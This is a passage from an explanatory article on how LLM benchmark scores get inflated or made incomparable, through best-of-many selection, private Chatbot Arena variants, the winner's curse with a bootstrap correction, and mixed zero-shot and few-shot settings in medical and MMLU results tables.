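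Repeated answers can also be alike. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, fixed the random seed and had four DeepSeek-R1-Distill models answer each question 16 times. For the two smallest models, the average score stopped changing after at most two answers, presumably because the same seed kept producing the same text. An average of 16 answers may therefore contain little more information than one answer. Scores still differed considerably between seeds, and with a favourable seed, a small model sometimes matched or beat a larger one. A developer who tried several fixed seeds and reported only the best average would benefit from luck.

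### Choosing among prompts

A prompt can score well because it is better or because of luck. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, used two automatic methods to search for good prompts for 11 open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro. They then scored the shortlisted prompts on questions not used in the search and compared several ways of reporting the result. The highest score was, on average, 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value.

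Part of that gap is the best prompt's real advantage over an average prompt, not luck, because the reference value is a weighted average over the shortlist with nearly equal weights. A prompt with 40% accuracy counts only about 10% more than one with 30%.

Another reporting rule in the same experiment gives a better estimate of how much luck raises the best score. It picks the best prompt on one part of the questions, scores that prompt on the rest, and averages the results over several random splits. These averages were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than the highest score on all the questions. Luck probably accounts for a little less than this difference, because using fewer questions to choose a prompt also makes the choice slightly worse.

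A favourable prompt can move a model up a ranking. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for uses such as search. They tried about 40 prompts on each of 11 tasks. bge-large rose from fifth place to third when it used its best prompts and the other five models kept their defaults. For most of the models, the published scores tended to be above the median over all prompts. This does not prove that the developers searched for favourable prompts, since they may have published the wording they used in training, and some published scores were far below the median. All six models were small, with at most 0.6 billion parameters.

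Some choices reliably raise a score without making the model more useful. On GPQA Diamond, Zhu and colleagues compared versions of the test that differed in the order of the options and the position of the correct answer. Models scored highest when the correct answer was always option A, which is the default in some public evaluation code, and most of the changes in score exceeded 5 points. This advantage would persist however often the evaluator repeated the test, but it doesn't help users, because they don't have lists of options in which the right one always comes first.

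### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where users write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site scores each model with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates competitors' strength from who beat whom.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers had tested many unreleased model variants on Chatbot Arena and could choose which results to publish. From January to March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta tested another 16 on the site's leaderboard for image tasks. According to the paper's conference abstract, the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also enters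 models on the leaderboard.

To measure the effect of choosing the best score, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Both scores had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the gap. Arena pointed this out in its reply, but that does not answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from this chance variation. The team also submitted two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release. They scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, though part of that gap may be a real difference in quality.

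The size of the bias is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives two incompatible results, a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. By the table of $d_k$ values and its formula, the first result requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants and the second about 27. Arena objected that the team had chosen this spread between variants arbitrarily. Its own simulation, based on data from the site, gave a gain of about 11 points for the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons, and one with an 11-point lead wins about 52%.

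The two simulations measure different things. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains that Arena simulated identical submissions, whose scores differ only by luck. Singh and colleagues gave their variants different true strengths, so their figure also includes the benefit of finding a better model. Arena considers this benefit legitimate because it believes a benchmark should help developers find their best model.

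Arena's argument is sound if the public gets the version that earned the score. With Llama 4, the leaderboard listed a different version from the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have disclosed more clearly that it had tuned the listed version to please human judges. Arena then added the downloadable version.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy as of April 2026, still lets developers test several variants before a release. If a model collected votes before its release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until the released model has received enough new votes. Luck in the earlier votes does not carry over to the new ones. But if the earlier votes remain in the calculation, an equal number of new votes only halves the bias. A fixed benchmark such as MedQA has no equivalent of new votes, because its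 questions stay the same.

### The winner's curse on leaderboards

The model with the highest benchmark score has probably been lucky with the questions, so its score tends to overstate its true accuracy. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, simulated two models with true accuracies of 50.0% and 50.5% on a test with 500 questions. The worse model won 43% of the time, and the winner's score averaged 51.5%, although its true accuracy averaged 50.3%.

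Scores spread out further in larger groups of models. Xu and colleagues point out that ten equally good models will typically span about 3 standard errors from first to last, since the table above puts the best 1.54 standard errors above the mean and the worst 1.54 below it. For scores of about 85% on MedQA, that is a spread of 3 points between models that are equally good. The spread would be smaller in practice because the models answer the same questions, which makes their scores correlated.

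Xu and colleagues estimate the bias with a bootstrap, a method that draws many artificial tests from the questions of the real one. They need to know how each model did on each question. The correction for first place works as follows:

1. Draw $m$ questions at random from the $N$ questions of the benchmark, allowing repeats. The number $m$ is $N^{0.9}$, rounded down, so a benchmark of 500 questions gives draws of 268.
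2. Score every model on the draw and rank the models again.
3. Take the model that comes first on the draw, and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the draw.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by $\sqrt{m/N}$, because scores on the smaller draws are noisier than scores on the full benchmark.
6. Subtract the result from the top score on the real leaderboard.

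The same steps give a correction for every other rank. If $D_b(k)$ is the score on draw $b$ of the model that ranks $k$-th on that draw, $F_b(k)$ is the same model's score on the full benchmark, and $B$ is the number of draws, the correction is

$$\hat{b}(k) = \sqrt{\frac{m}{N}} \cdot \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \bigl( D_b(k) - F_b(k) \bigr)$$

The full benchmark thus stands in for the truth, and each draw for a benchmark. The draws are smaller than the benchmark because even equally good models differ a little in their published scores, and with full-size draws these accidental differences would too often look real. Smaller draws are noisy enough to change the order of such models but usually preserve large gaps.

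Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven of them. These are five of the 14:

| Benchmark | Questions or tasks | Models | Top score | Corrected top score | Models in the leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 | 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 78.30 | 13 |
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.21 | 82.01 | 5 |
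| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 65.93 | 5 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 | 19 |

The leading group contains the models that the test can't clearly separate from the top entry. Xu and colleagues record each model's rank on every draw and take the range that covers at least 80% of its ranks. Models belong to the same group if their ranges share at least one rank. On 12 of the 14 benchmarks, the leading group had more than one model.

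SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software engineering tasks. On its February 2026 leaderboard, two entries tied for first place at 79.2%, and the correction lowers both to 78.3%. The tied entries came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-place entry in 26.4%. During 2025, the record on this benchmark rose 13 times, seven of them by less than the 0.9-point correction. An increase that small is weak evidence that the new model is better.

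Xu and colleagues tested the correction by splitting each benchmark in half at random, 200 times. They ranked the models on one half and scored them again on the other. The top model's score on the first half was too high by an average of 2.38 points, and the correction reduced the error to 0.73 points. In simulations modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where the true accuracies were known, it reduced the average bias from 1.41 to 0.21 points. But the typical (root-mean-square) error of a single top score fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points. The correction removes most of the bias but little of the random error, so the leaders' true accuracy may still differ from 78.3%.

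The method can also correct too much. In another simulation with two models, one was better by 10 points and almost always won, so its score had almost no bias, but the bootstrap still subtracted about 0.2 points. The theory behind the method assumes that questions are independent and that models are either exactly equal or clearly different, whereas real models often differ by small amounts. There is also no general rule for choosing $m$. In a robustness check on SWE-bench Verified, the correction ranged from 1.12 to 1.20 points depending on how Xu and colleagues grouped the tasks, so the 0.9 is also approximate.

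Adding questions to the test reduces the winner's curse, but halving the bias takes about four times as many questions. The bootstrap correction accounts only for chance in which questions are on the test. If every entry on a leaderboard is already the best of ten runs, the bootstrap does not remove the inflation from picking the best run.

### How many hidden tries can a lead survive?

Readers rarely know how many variants a developer tested privately, so Yang and Chen calculate the maximum number the developer could have tested for the published lead to still be convincing.

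They start with $z$, the lead over a particular competitor divided by its standard error, which they get from a paired comparison of the two models' answers. If the developer tested only one model and it was no better than the competitor, a lead of $z = 1.64$ or more would occur 5% of the time at most. With $k$ variants that are all exactly as good as the competitor, the probability that at least one of them leads by $z$ or more is

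$$p_k(z) = 1 - \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \Phi\!\left(\frac{z - \sqrt{r}\,g}{\sqrt{1-r}}\right)^{k} \varphi(g)\,dg$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the variants' leads, and the integral averages over $g$, the luck that the leads share. The leads share some luck even if the variants' scores are independent, because each lead is a variant's score minus the same competitor's score. The largest $k$ for which $p_k(z)$ is at most 5% is the number of variants that could have been tried with the lead still statistically significant. Outsiders don't know how similar the variants were, so Yang and Chen calculate this number for a range of assumed minimum correlations between the variants' scores, and call the result a sensitivity curve.

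The model in first place on the original version of the Open LLM Leaderboard had a lead of $z = 2.61$, which a single variant would achieve by luck about 0.45% of the time. Bonferroni's correction, the simplest, multiplies that probability by the number of variants tried. Since 11 times 0.45% is just under 5%, the lead is still significant at the 5% level if the model was the best of up to 11 variants. Yang and Chen's formula, which also accounts for the similarity between variants, raises that limit to between 13 and 17, depending on the assumed correlation.

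Some inputs to the formula are estimates. When Yang and Chen allowed for this uncertainty, the number fell to eight at an assumed correlation of 0.56. They also used Meta's 27 variants as a reference point, although Meta tested those on a different leaderboard. The lead would survive 27 tries only if the variants' scores had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 with the allowance for uncertainty. By contrast, a lead of $z = 3.01$ for the model in fourth place on the leaderboard's second version survived 27 tries at a correlation of 0.56, with or without the allowance.

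Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers on the original leaderboard. In 391 of them, the higher-ranked model's lead was not statistically significant, even assuming its developer had tested nothing in private. The median $z$ was 0.17. Sampling error already explains such leads, so hidden tries hardly matter for them. The leaderboard had 395 models, so neighbours were bound to have similar scores, and the result does not apply to models far apart in the ranking.

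The method's weak point is that outsiders have to assume the correlation. Even for variants that anyone can test, the correlation depends on how it is calculated. Yang and Chen trained five variants of one small model and tested them on MMLU and GSM8K. The correlation was 0.90 when they pooled all the questions, but only 0.46 for the average of the two benchmark scores, the kind of figure the leaderboard ranks by. GSM8K supplied less than a tenth of the questions but 91% of the variance in that average, because a score on a smaller test is noisier. When Yang and Chen resampled whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions, the correlation rose to 0.92.

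The method also assumes that the developer fixed the set of variants in advance, so it does not cover a developer who uses the benchmark results to decide how to train the next variant. If a lead passes the test, at least one of the variants is probably better than the competitor, but it may not be the published one. Failing the test is not evidence that the developer tested variants secretly.

The sensitivity curve and the bootstrap by Xu and colleagues both require each model's result on each question. A table of copied scores doesn't contain those results, so a reader can't apply either correction to it.

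### Does a best score show what a model can do?

One defence of best scores is that they show what a model can do when someone uses it well. This is fair if the developer made the selection on separate data and a user can repeat the procedure.

Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on 300 practice questions, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 85%. The best one may score 88% or 89% by luck. On the 1,273 test questions of MedQA, the same prompt will score about 85% on average, because its luck on the practice questions doesn't carry over. If one prompt has a true accuracy of 88% and the developer finds it, it will average 88% on the test questions. Testing on separate questions therefore removes the gain from luck and keeps the real gain. This works only if the developer doesn't choose another prompt after seeing the test result, since the test questions would then have been used to choose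 the prompt.

Medical benchmarks don't always make it easy to choose a prompt on one set of questions and report the score on another. MedMCQA scores come from the validation questions, which developers normally use to choose between prompts and settings. If a team uses them for both purposes, its reported score is partly due to luck. The team could avoid this by choosing its prompt on some of the benchmark's many training questions.

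Whether a user can repeat the procedure depends on what the developer selected:

- A user can't repeat the selection of the best run, because that takes an answer key.
- A user can repeat a prompt or a voting method if the developer has published it and the user can afford the extra computation. Google's best MedQA result for Med-PaLM 2, the successor to Med-PaLM, is useful to a reader only together with the method that produced it.
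- A user benefits from the selection of a model variant if the developer releases that variant.

A best score can meet both conditions and still make a comparison unfair. If a developer searches through 50 prompts for its own model and a competitor's model gets a default prompt, the gap between their scores partly reflects the search. Zhang and colleagues propose treating prompt search as part of what the benchmark measures. The score is then the accuracy a developer can expect on new questions after a search with a given budget, such as 500,000 or 6.5 million tokens. Two models are comparable in this respect if both had the same budget.

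## Can zero-shot and few-shot results be compared?

Comparing one model's zero-shot score with another's few-shot score doesn't normally show which model is better. Including solved examples in the prompt raises some models' scores by more than 10 points and lowers others' by as much, and the same model can gain on one test and lose on another. No standard correction can therefore convert one kind of score into the other.

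### What solved examples do

Solved examples show a model the expected answer format. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B between one and 16 solved problems from GSM8K. Each solution ended in the benchmark's own format, four hash signs followed by the number. They then extracted the model's answers either with a script that searched the output for the hash signs or by prompting the model to return only its final number.

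| Solved examples in the prompt | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, script searches for hash signs | 3.0% | 14.7% | 52.8% | 72.9% | 81.1% |
| Accuracy, model returns only the number | 86.9% | 85.8% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 84.5% |

The second row shows that the model could already solve the problems and learned only to write the hash signs from the examples, although the first row alone might suggest that it learned mathematics. An instruction about the format worked almost as well. With that instruction and a single example, the script found enough answers for a score of 83.3%.

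Format matters in medical benchmarks too. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations*, had LLaMA 2 13B assign topics to 315 abstracts about cancer. Without examples, 102 of its answers did not address the request, including one that was a request for the list of topics. With one example, there were no such answers.

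Examples also show a model what the task is when the instructions leave room for judgement. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) compares text classification results from prompts with no examples and prompts with four. With examples, GPT-5.2 usually gained 1% to 3%, and 3.9% on detecting sarcasm, where people disagree about what counts as sarcastic. The smaller Qwen3-8B often gained more than 10%, although it lost about 4% on one test with a plain prompt.

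A model can also be influenced by accidental features of the examples. If the correct answer was A in most of them, the model may choose A more often whatever the question. Adding examples may not remove this bias, because the new ones may have the same feature.

### Which models still need examples?

A base model only continues text, so it may follow an exam question with another question unless solved examples in the prompt show that an answer comes next. Instruction-tuned models are further trained on requests and responses, so they usually answer without examples.

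Even a base model can score nearly as well without examples as with them if the procedure forces it to give a valid answer. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) used a template that ended with "Answer:" and an opening bracket, and restricted the model's output to a valid answer letter. GPT-4-base, the version of GPT-4 before instruction tuning, scored 81.4% on the five-option version of MedQA with no examples and 82.3% with five. The released GPT-4 gained more from the examples, rising from 74.7% to 78.6%.

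Models trained to reason step by step often do worse with examples, at least in mathematics. Pushkin and colleagues tested three models on GSM8K and averaged the few-shot results over ten random selections of examples. The table gives the scores with answers extracted by a further prompt where the model had examples:

| Model | Question only | With "Let's think step by step" | Eight examples from GSM8K | Eight examples written by the model |
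|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B (mathematics) | 83.8% | 86.1% | 73.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (general) | 88.6% | 90.9% | 86.4% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (general) | 67.3% | 81.4% | 79.8% | 75.8% |

Mathstral leads Llama by 16.5 points when both get only the question, but trails it by 6.8 points when both get eight examples from GSM8K. Llama reasons before it answers only if the prompt includes examples or the short instruction, while Mathstral does so without either. Pushkin and colleagues think the GSM8K examples lower Mathstral's score because imitating the style of the human-written solutions interferes with solving the problem. Examples that Mathstral had written itself lowered its score by only half a point, which supports this explanation.

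High-quality examples can lower accuracy too. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five open reasoning models long worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to problems chosen for their similarity to the one being solved. Accuracy fell for every model on both AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. One example lowered it by 6 to 16 points on AIME and 1 to 5 on GPQA Diamond. Three examples lowered it by up to 35 points on AIME and 8 on GPQA Diamond.

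The models sometimes copied a method that did not fit. In one case, the example problem did not allow two neighbouring seats to be taken. The new problem ruled out only three occupied seats in a row, but the model applied the stricter rule from the example. The example solutions in this experiment were full reasoning traces, much longer than the usual benchmark examples, so the experiment doesn't show that short examples would be as harmful.

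The examples contained useful information. Wang and colleagues also had models extract a strategy from the example and then solve the new problem without the example in view. With this method, GPT-4.1's score on AIME 2025 rose from 34% to 48%. The label "one-shot" could describe either this method, which tends to raise scores, or keeping the example in view, which tends to lower them.

Two other comparisons also favour zero-shot prompts for strong models, with exceptions. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), eight examples usually gave results equal to or worse than none, even when the researchers chose them carefully. *Absurd World* (2026) tests reasoning about deliberately unrealistic situations. On its questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 100% without examples and 88% to 98% with them, depending on the question set, but Qwen-2.5-72B scored at least 97% on every set with examples.

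According to Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek chose to evaluate its reasoning models zero-shot because the standard examples might lower the models' scores. The reason is sensible, but the change makes the new scores harder to compare with older few-shot ones.

The choice of setting can also determine whether a new method appears to work. *LogicDiff* (2026) proposes a method for LLaDA, a model that fills in masked words in stages instead of writing from left to right. The method raised LLaDA's zero-shot score on GSM8K from 22.0% to 60.7%. Under the model's official test procedure, which uses eight examples, LLaDA scored 70.0% with or without the method. Readers who saw only the zero-shot results would not know that the gain of nearly 39 points disappears under the official procedure. The output limit was also twice as high in the eight-shot test, so the examples may not account for the whole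 difference between 22.0% and 70.0%.

### Why did examples hurt MedGemma?

In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested MedGemma-4B, a small open medical model from Google, on the 4,183 validation questions of MedMCQA. They used greedy decoding for every prompt. They also read the model's probabilities for the letters A to D directly.

| Procedure | Accuracy | Share of answers that were A |
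|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities read directly | 51.8% | Not reported |
| Zero-shot, letter only | 47.6% | 45.9% |
| Question and options without instructions | 43.0% | 41.2% |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| Three examples with chain-of-thought | 40.8% | 68.4% |
| Three examples, letter only | 35.7% | 76.0% |

The standard error of each score is about 0.8 points, so chance in the choice of questions can't explain the 11.9-point loss with three examples. Judging by the last column, a better explanation is that MedGemma answered A too often. With three examples, it answered A three times out of four, although A was correct for only 32.2% of the questions. A program that always answered A would have scored 32.2%, just 3.5 points below MedGemma.

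The model may have copied the answer letters of those examples. Sadanandan and Behzadan planned to test this with other sets of examples, with balanced answer letters and different orders, but their paper gives no results for them. The paper also describes the three examples in one place as curated and in another as randomly sampled. Three other examples might therefore have caused a smaller loss.

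The chain-of-thought result has a different weakness, because the output was limited to 256 tokens and the script took the first valid letter it found. One question describes a baby with a white patch in the mouth, and the correct answer is D, candidiasis. MedGemma's reasoning began with "A) Tuberculosis", which the output described as unlikely, then went on to B and reached the token limit, so the script recorded A.

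Under this rule, even a finished answer could count as wrong. If the script took the first letter literally, a response that discussed the options in order and concluded with D would be scored as A. Sadanandan and Behzadan argue that extraction can't explain the 5.7-point loss, because the script failed on only 2.1% of the chain-of-thought outputs and 1.4% of the direct ones. But those figures cover only outputs in which the script found no valid answer, not those in which it found the wrong letter.

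The paper prints two more chain-of-thought errors with their options, one about gout and one about cranial nerves. The recorded answer was A in both, and neither printed passage states a conclusion. The paper attributes these errors to overthinking, but the token limit and the script could also have caused them. It does not report how many answers reached the limit. Repeating the test with a higher limit and a script that reads the final answer would show how much of the loss they caused. The limit probably did not cause the larger loss with letter-only examples, since a letter takes only one token. A faulty script could still have contributed if the model repeated the options before it answered.

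The reported scores are also inconsistent. In a question-by-question comparison, the direct and chain-of-thought prompts both succeeded on 1,511 questions, and only the direct prompt succeeded on another 750. By that count, the direct prompt answered 2,261 questions correctly, or 54.1%, but its reported score is 47.6%. Chain-of-thought scored 48.4% by the same count, but its reported score is 41.9%. The gap is 5.7 points either way. But if 54.1% is right, the direct prompt beat reading the letter probabilities, which scored 51.8% and which Sadanandan and Behzadan present as the best method.

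*MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) gives Google's own score for the model on MedMCQA as 55.7%, and *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) repeats it. This is 20 points above the three-shot score in the prompt study. A table that compared MedGemma's three-shot score with the best score a competitor's developer reported could make MedGemma look far worse than it is. The study is good evidence that the procedure can matter this much for a small medical model, but it doesn't show that examples harm medical models in general.

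### Does "zero-shot" describe one procedure?

Chen and colleagues ran a broader study, testing GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 13B on 12 biomedical datasets with zero, one and five examples. The tasks ranged from finding disease names to answering exam questions and summarising papers. Five examples raised the average score from 0.381 to 0.405 for GPT-3.5, from 0.456 to 0.486 for GPT-4 and from 0.236 to 0.287 for LLaMA 2. GPT-4's scores improved on nine of the 12 datasets and were almost unchanged on the other three.

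These averages hide large differences between datasets. On PubMedQA, GPT-3.5 scored 65.6% without examples, 46.0% with one and 69.2% with five. GPT-4 scored 62.8%, 71.0% and 75.8%. GPT-3.5 was 2.8 points ahead without examples, which is within sampling error on 500 questions, but 25 points behind with one. The one-shot test used the same randomly chosen example for every question, so a different example might have given a much smaller gap.

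Nori and colleagues had tested the same two models two years earlier, also with zero and five examples. The MedQA scores below are for the US version with five options:

| Test and model | Zero-shot, Chen and colleagues | Zero-shot, Nori and colleagues | Five-shot, Chen and colleagues | Five-shot, Nori and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, GPT-3.5 | 49.9% | 44.6% | 52.1% | 47.1% |
| MedQA, GPT-4 | 71.6% | 74.7% | 76.5% | 78.6% |
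| PubMedQA, GPT-3.5 | 65.6% | 71.6% | 69.2% | 60.2% |
| PubMedQA, GPT-4 | 62.8% | 75.2% | 75.8% | 74.4% |

The zero-shot MedQA scores differ between the two studies by 5.3 points for GPT-3.5 and 3.1 for GPT-4, in opposite directions, so GPT-4's lead is about 22 points in one study and 30 in the other. Chen and colleagues call the results consistent, which is fair in that both show GPT-4 to be much better than GPT-3.5, but scores that vary this much could not reliably rank two models 3 points apart.

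The two studies' results differ more on PubMedQA. GPT-4's zero-shot scores are more than 12 points apart, and the studies rank the models in opposite orders. Adding five examples raised GPT-3.5's score by 3.6 points in one study and lowered it by 11.4 points in the other.

Several differences in procedure could be responsible. Nori and colleagues forced the model to answer immediately with a single letter or word. Chen and colleagues let it write freely, gave it more detailed instructions about the task, and extracted unclear answers by hand. They also used model versions from June 2023, which are newer than the earlier paper. Both studies are correctly labelled "zero-shot", but the label doesn't describe any of these differences.

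"Five-shot" can also describe different setups. Chen and colleagues used the same five random training examples for every question, while Nori and colleagues drew five new ones for each question from the rest of the dataset. Chen and colleagues also tested using the training examples most similar to each question. When GPT-4 assigned topics to papers about COVID-19, its F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrong topics, was 0.608 with five fixed examples and 0.706 with the five most similar ones.

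The choice of examples doesn't always matter this much. Nori and colleagues compared random examples with ones clinicians had selected, and GPT-4's accuracy changed by at most 1 point on MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA.

Sometimes a few-shot score is mislabeled as zero-shot. In their introduction, Nori and colleagues give 86.65% as GPT-4's zero-shot average on a set of official practice exams, but their results tables list that as the five-shot score and 83.76% as the zero-shot score. Copying the number from the introduction would overstate the zero-shot score by about 3 points.

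### How did Gemini Ultra overtake GPT-4?

The best-known comparison across settings dates from December 2023, when Google compared its largest Gemini model, Gemini Ultra, with GPT-4 on MMLU. *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) reported that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% and was the first model to outperform human experts, who scored 89.8%. Google's product page showed the result beside GPT-4's 86.4%. GPT-4's score was a five-shot result, whereas Gemini Ultra's came from 32 sampled chains of thought per question. Google acknowledged in a footnote on the page that the prompting techniques differed.

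The technical report, *Gemini* (2023), contains the results needed for a fairer comparison:

| Procedure on MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 by 2.7 points |
| Greedy decoding without chain-of-thought | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 by 0.2 points |
| 32 chains of thought | 85.0% | About 87.3% | GPT-4 by about 2.3 points |
| 32 chains of thought with routing | 90.0% | 87.3% | Gemini Ultra by 2.7 points |

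GPT-4 leads under three of the four procedures, and Gemini Ultra leads only under the one Google chose for its headline. The headline lead of 3.6 points doesn't appear in any row, because it is Gemini Ultra's score in the last row minus GPT-4's in the first.

Routing means that the software chooses between two answers to each question:

1. The model writes 32 chains of thought, each ending in an answer.
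2. If enough of these answers agree, the software takes the most common one.
3. If too few agree, it discards them and uses the model's greedy answer without chain-of-thought.

Google set the required level of agreement separately for each model, using validation questions.

Routing between two methods can score higher than either alone if they do well on different questions and the level of agreement among the sampled answers shows which method to trust. Suppose that the 32 answers mostly agree on 80% of the questions, where the vote is right 95% of the time and the greedy answer 88%. On the other 20%, the vote is right 45% of the time and the greedy answer 68%. Using the vote for every question would score 85%, and using the greedy answer for every question would score 84%. Using the vote on the first group and the greedy answer on the second would score 89.6%. GPT-4 gained almost nothing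 from routing beyond what it had already gained from the 32 chains of thought.

The comparison in the last row is legitimate, since both models went through the same procedure and Google tuned the threshold on separate questions. It supports the claim that Gemini Ultra did better with this method. But Google developed the method while working on Gemini, and nobody made a comparable effort to find a method that suited GPT-4. The result is also of little use for judging how well either model would do for a user who gets a single answer to each question.

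The technical report's label for the winning score, "CoT@32", also caused confusion. The 32 is the number of samples, but *Google's Multimodal Challenger*, an article about the launch, mistakenly described the 32 as the number of solved examples in the prompt.

The report's GSM8K comparison, like its MMLU comparison, mixed evaluation methods. Gemini Ultra's score came from a majority vote among 32 answers, GPT-4's from five-shot chain-of-thought prompting after fine-tuning, Claude 2's from a zero-shot prompt and Grok 1's from an eight-shot prompt. The report printed these settings under the scores, so a careful reader could at least see that they differed.

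### Which comparisons are valid?

Researchers can compare models under the same setting, whether zero-shot or few-shot, if the rest of the procedure also matches, including the choice of examples. The result may not hold in another setting, as the reversal between Mathstral and Llama shows. A shared prompt may also suit one model better than another.

Reporting both settings for every model is more informative. In the Gemini report, the two MMLU rows, one for five-shot prompts and one for routed chains of thought, show that the ranking depends on the procedure. Readers who plan to use a model without examples can look at the zero-shot scores, and those who can supply good examples can look at the few-shot ones. This takes twice as many test runs, but zero-shot prompts are short, so they need relatively little compute.

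Comparing models at their best settings is also valid if the developer searches equally hard for every model, chooses the settings on questions not used for scoring and reports what the search covered. One model may then use a zero-shot prompt and another a five-shot prompt, and their scores can still be compared because both models had the same search. Pushkin and colleagues report results for 32 combinations of prompt and extraction method for each model on the GSM8K test questions. Mathstral's best score is 86.1% and Llama's is 84.4%, but comparing these two scores would not be a fair test of the 1.7-point lead, because the settings would be chosen and scored on the same questions.

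A table with a zero-shot score for one model and a few-shot score for another meets none of these conditions. It can still support a conclusion if the gap is large enough and other tests show how much the setting matters for those models. On five-option MedQA, GPT-4's lowest score in Chen et al. and Nori et al. is 71.6% and GPT-3.5's highest is 52.1%, so GPT-4 leads whichever of their zero-shot and five-shot results are compared. A mixed comparison can't establish which model is better when the gap is only 3 or 4 points, as in the Gemini headline.

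## How did medical results tables come to mix different settings?

Developers of medical models raised their MedQA scores with increasingly elaborate procedures and often published the best result for each benchmark. Their papers usually described the procedures, but other researchers, who couldn't run many of these models themselves, copied only the scores into their own tables.

### The MedQA record

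In December 2022, Google's general-purpose model Flan-PaLM scored 67.6% on four-option MedQA. According to *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, this was 17.3 points above the previous best. The team prompted the model with few-shot examples that included chains of thought and took the most common of 11 answers to each question. Med-PaLM, which the team made by adapting Flan-PaLM to medicine, scored 67.2%.

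Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, reported four MedQA scores for its successor, Med-PaLM 2. The table puts them beside the other well-known results of the period:

| Model | MedQA | Procedure | Answers generated per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, a GPT-3.5 model (2022) | 60.2% | Chain-of-thought, vote | 100 |
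| Flan-PaLM (2022) | 67.6% | Few-shot chain-of-thought, vote | 11 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 81.4% | Five-shot | 1 |
| Med-PaLM 2 (2023) | 79.7% | Five-shot | 1 |
| Med-PaLM 2 | 83.7% | Few-shot chain-of-thought, vote | 11 |
| Med-PaLM 2 | 85.4% | Ensemble refinement | 44 |
| Med-PaLM 2, version tuned only on MedQA | 86.5% | Not named beside the score | Not named beside the score |
| GPT-4 with Medprompt (2023) | 90.2% | Five similar examples, chain-of-thought, vote | 5 |
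| o1-preview (2024) | 96.0% | Zero-shot, with built-in reasoning | 1 |

Most of the improvement from Google's Flan-PaLM to its Med-PaLM 2 remains when both are tested with much the same procedure. With a vote among 11 chains of thought, Flan-PaLM scored 67.6% and Med-PaLM 2 scored 83.7%. This is a gain of about 16 points, compared with 19 points between their best scores.

The comparison with GPT-4 depends much more on the procedure. The main results table in the Med-PaLM 2 paper lists Med-PaLM 2's scores of 85.4% and 86.5% beside GPT-4's five-shot score of 81.4%. Med-PaLM 2's five-shot score, 79.7%, is in a separate table. With five examples each, GPT-4 led by 1.7 points, a difference within sampling error, even though Google had fine-tuned Med-PaLM 2 on MedQA's training questions.

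### Ensemble refinement

Ensemble refinement extends self-consistency by letting the model read its own attempts before it settles on an answer:

1. The model receives a few-shot chain-of-thought prompt and the question, and the software samples 11 explanations, each with an answer.
2. The model receives the same prompt and question again, followed by all 11 explanations, and writes a refined explanation and answer.
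3. The software repeats the second step 33 times, again with random sampling.
4. The most frequent of the 33 refined answers counts as the model's answer.

If six of the first 11 explanations choose B and five choose C, a simple vote picks B, even if the five mention a blood test that rules out B. In ensemble refinement, the model can use the blood test result to change its answer to C. A bad argument could also lead it to a wrong answer, so the method may not help.

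On some datasets it didn't. These are Med-PaLM 2's scores on three of the nine tests in the paper:

| Procedure | MedQA | PubMedQA | MMLU professional medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-shot | 79.7% | 79.2% | 95.2% |
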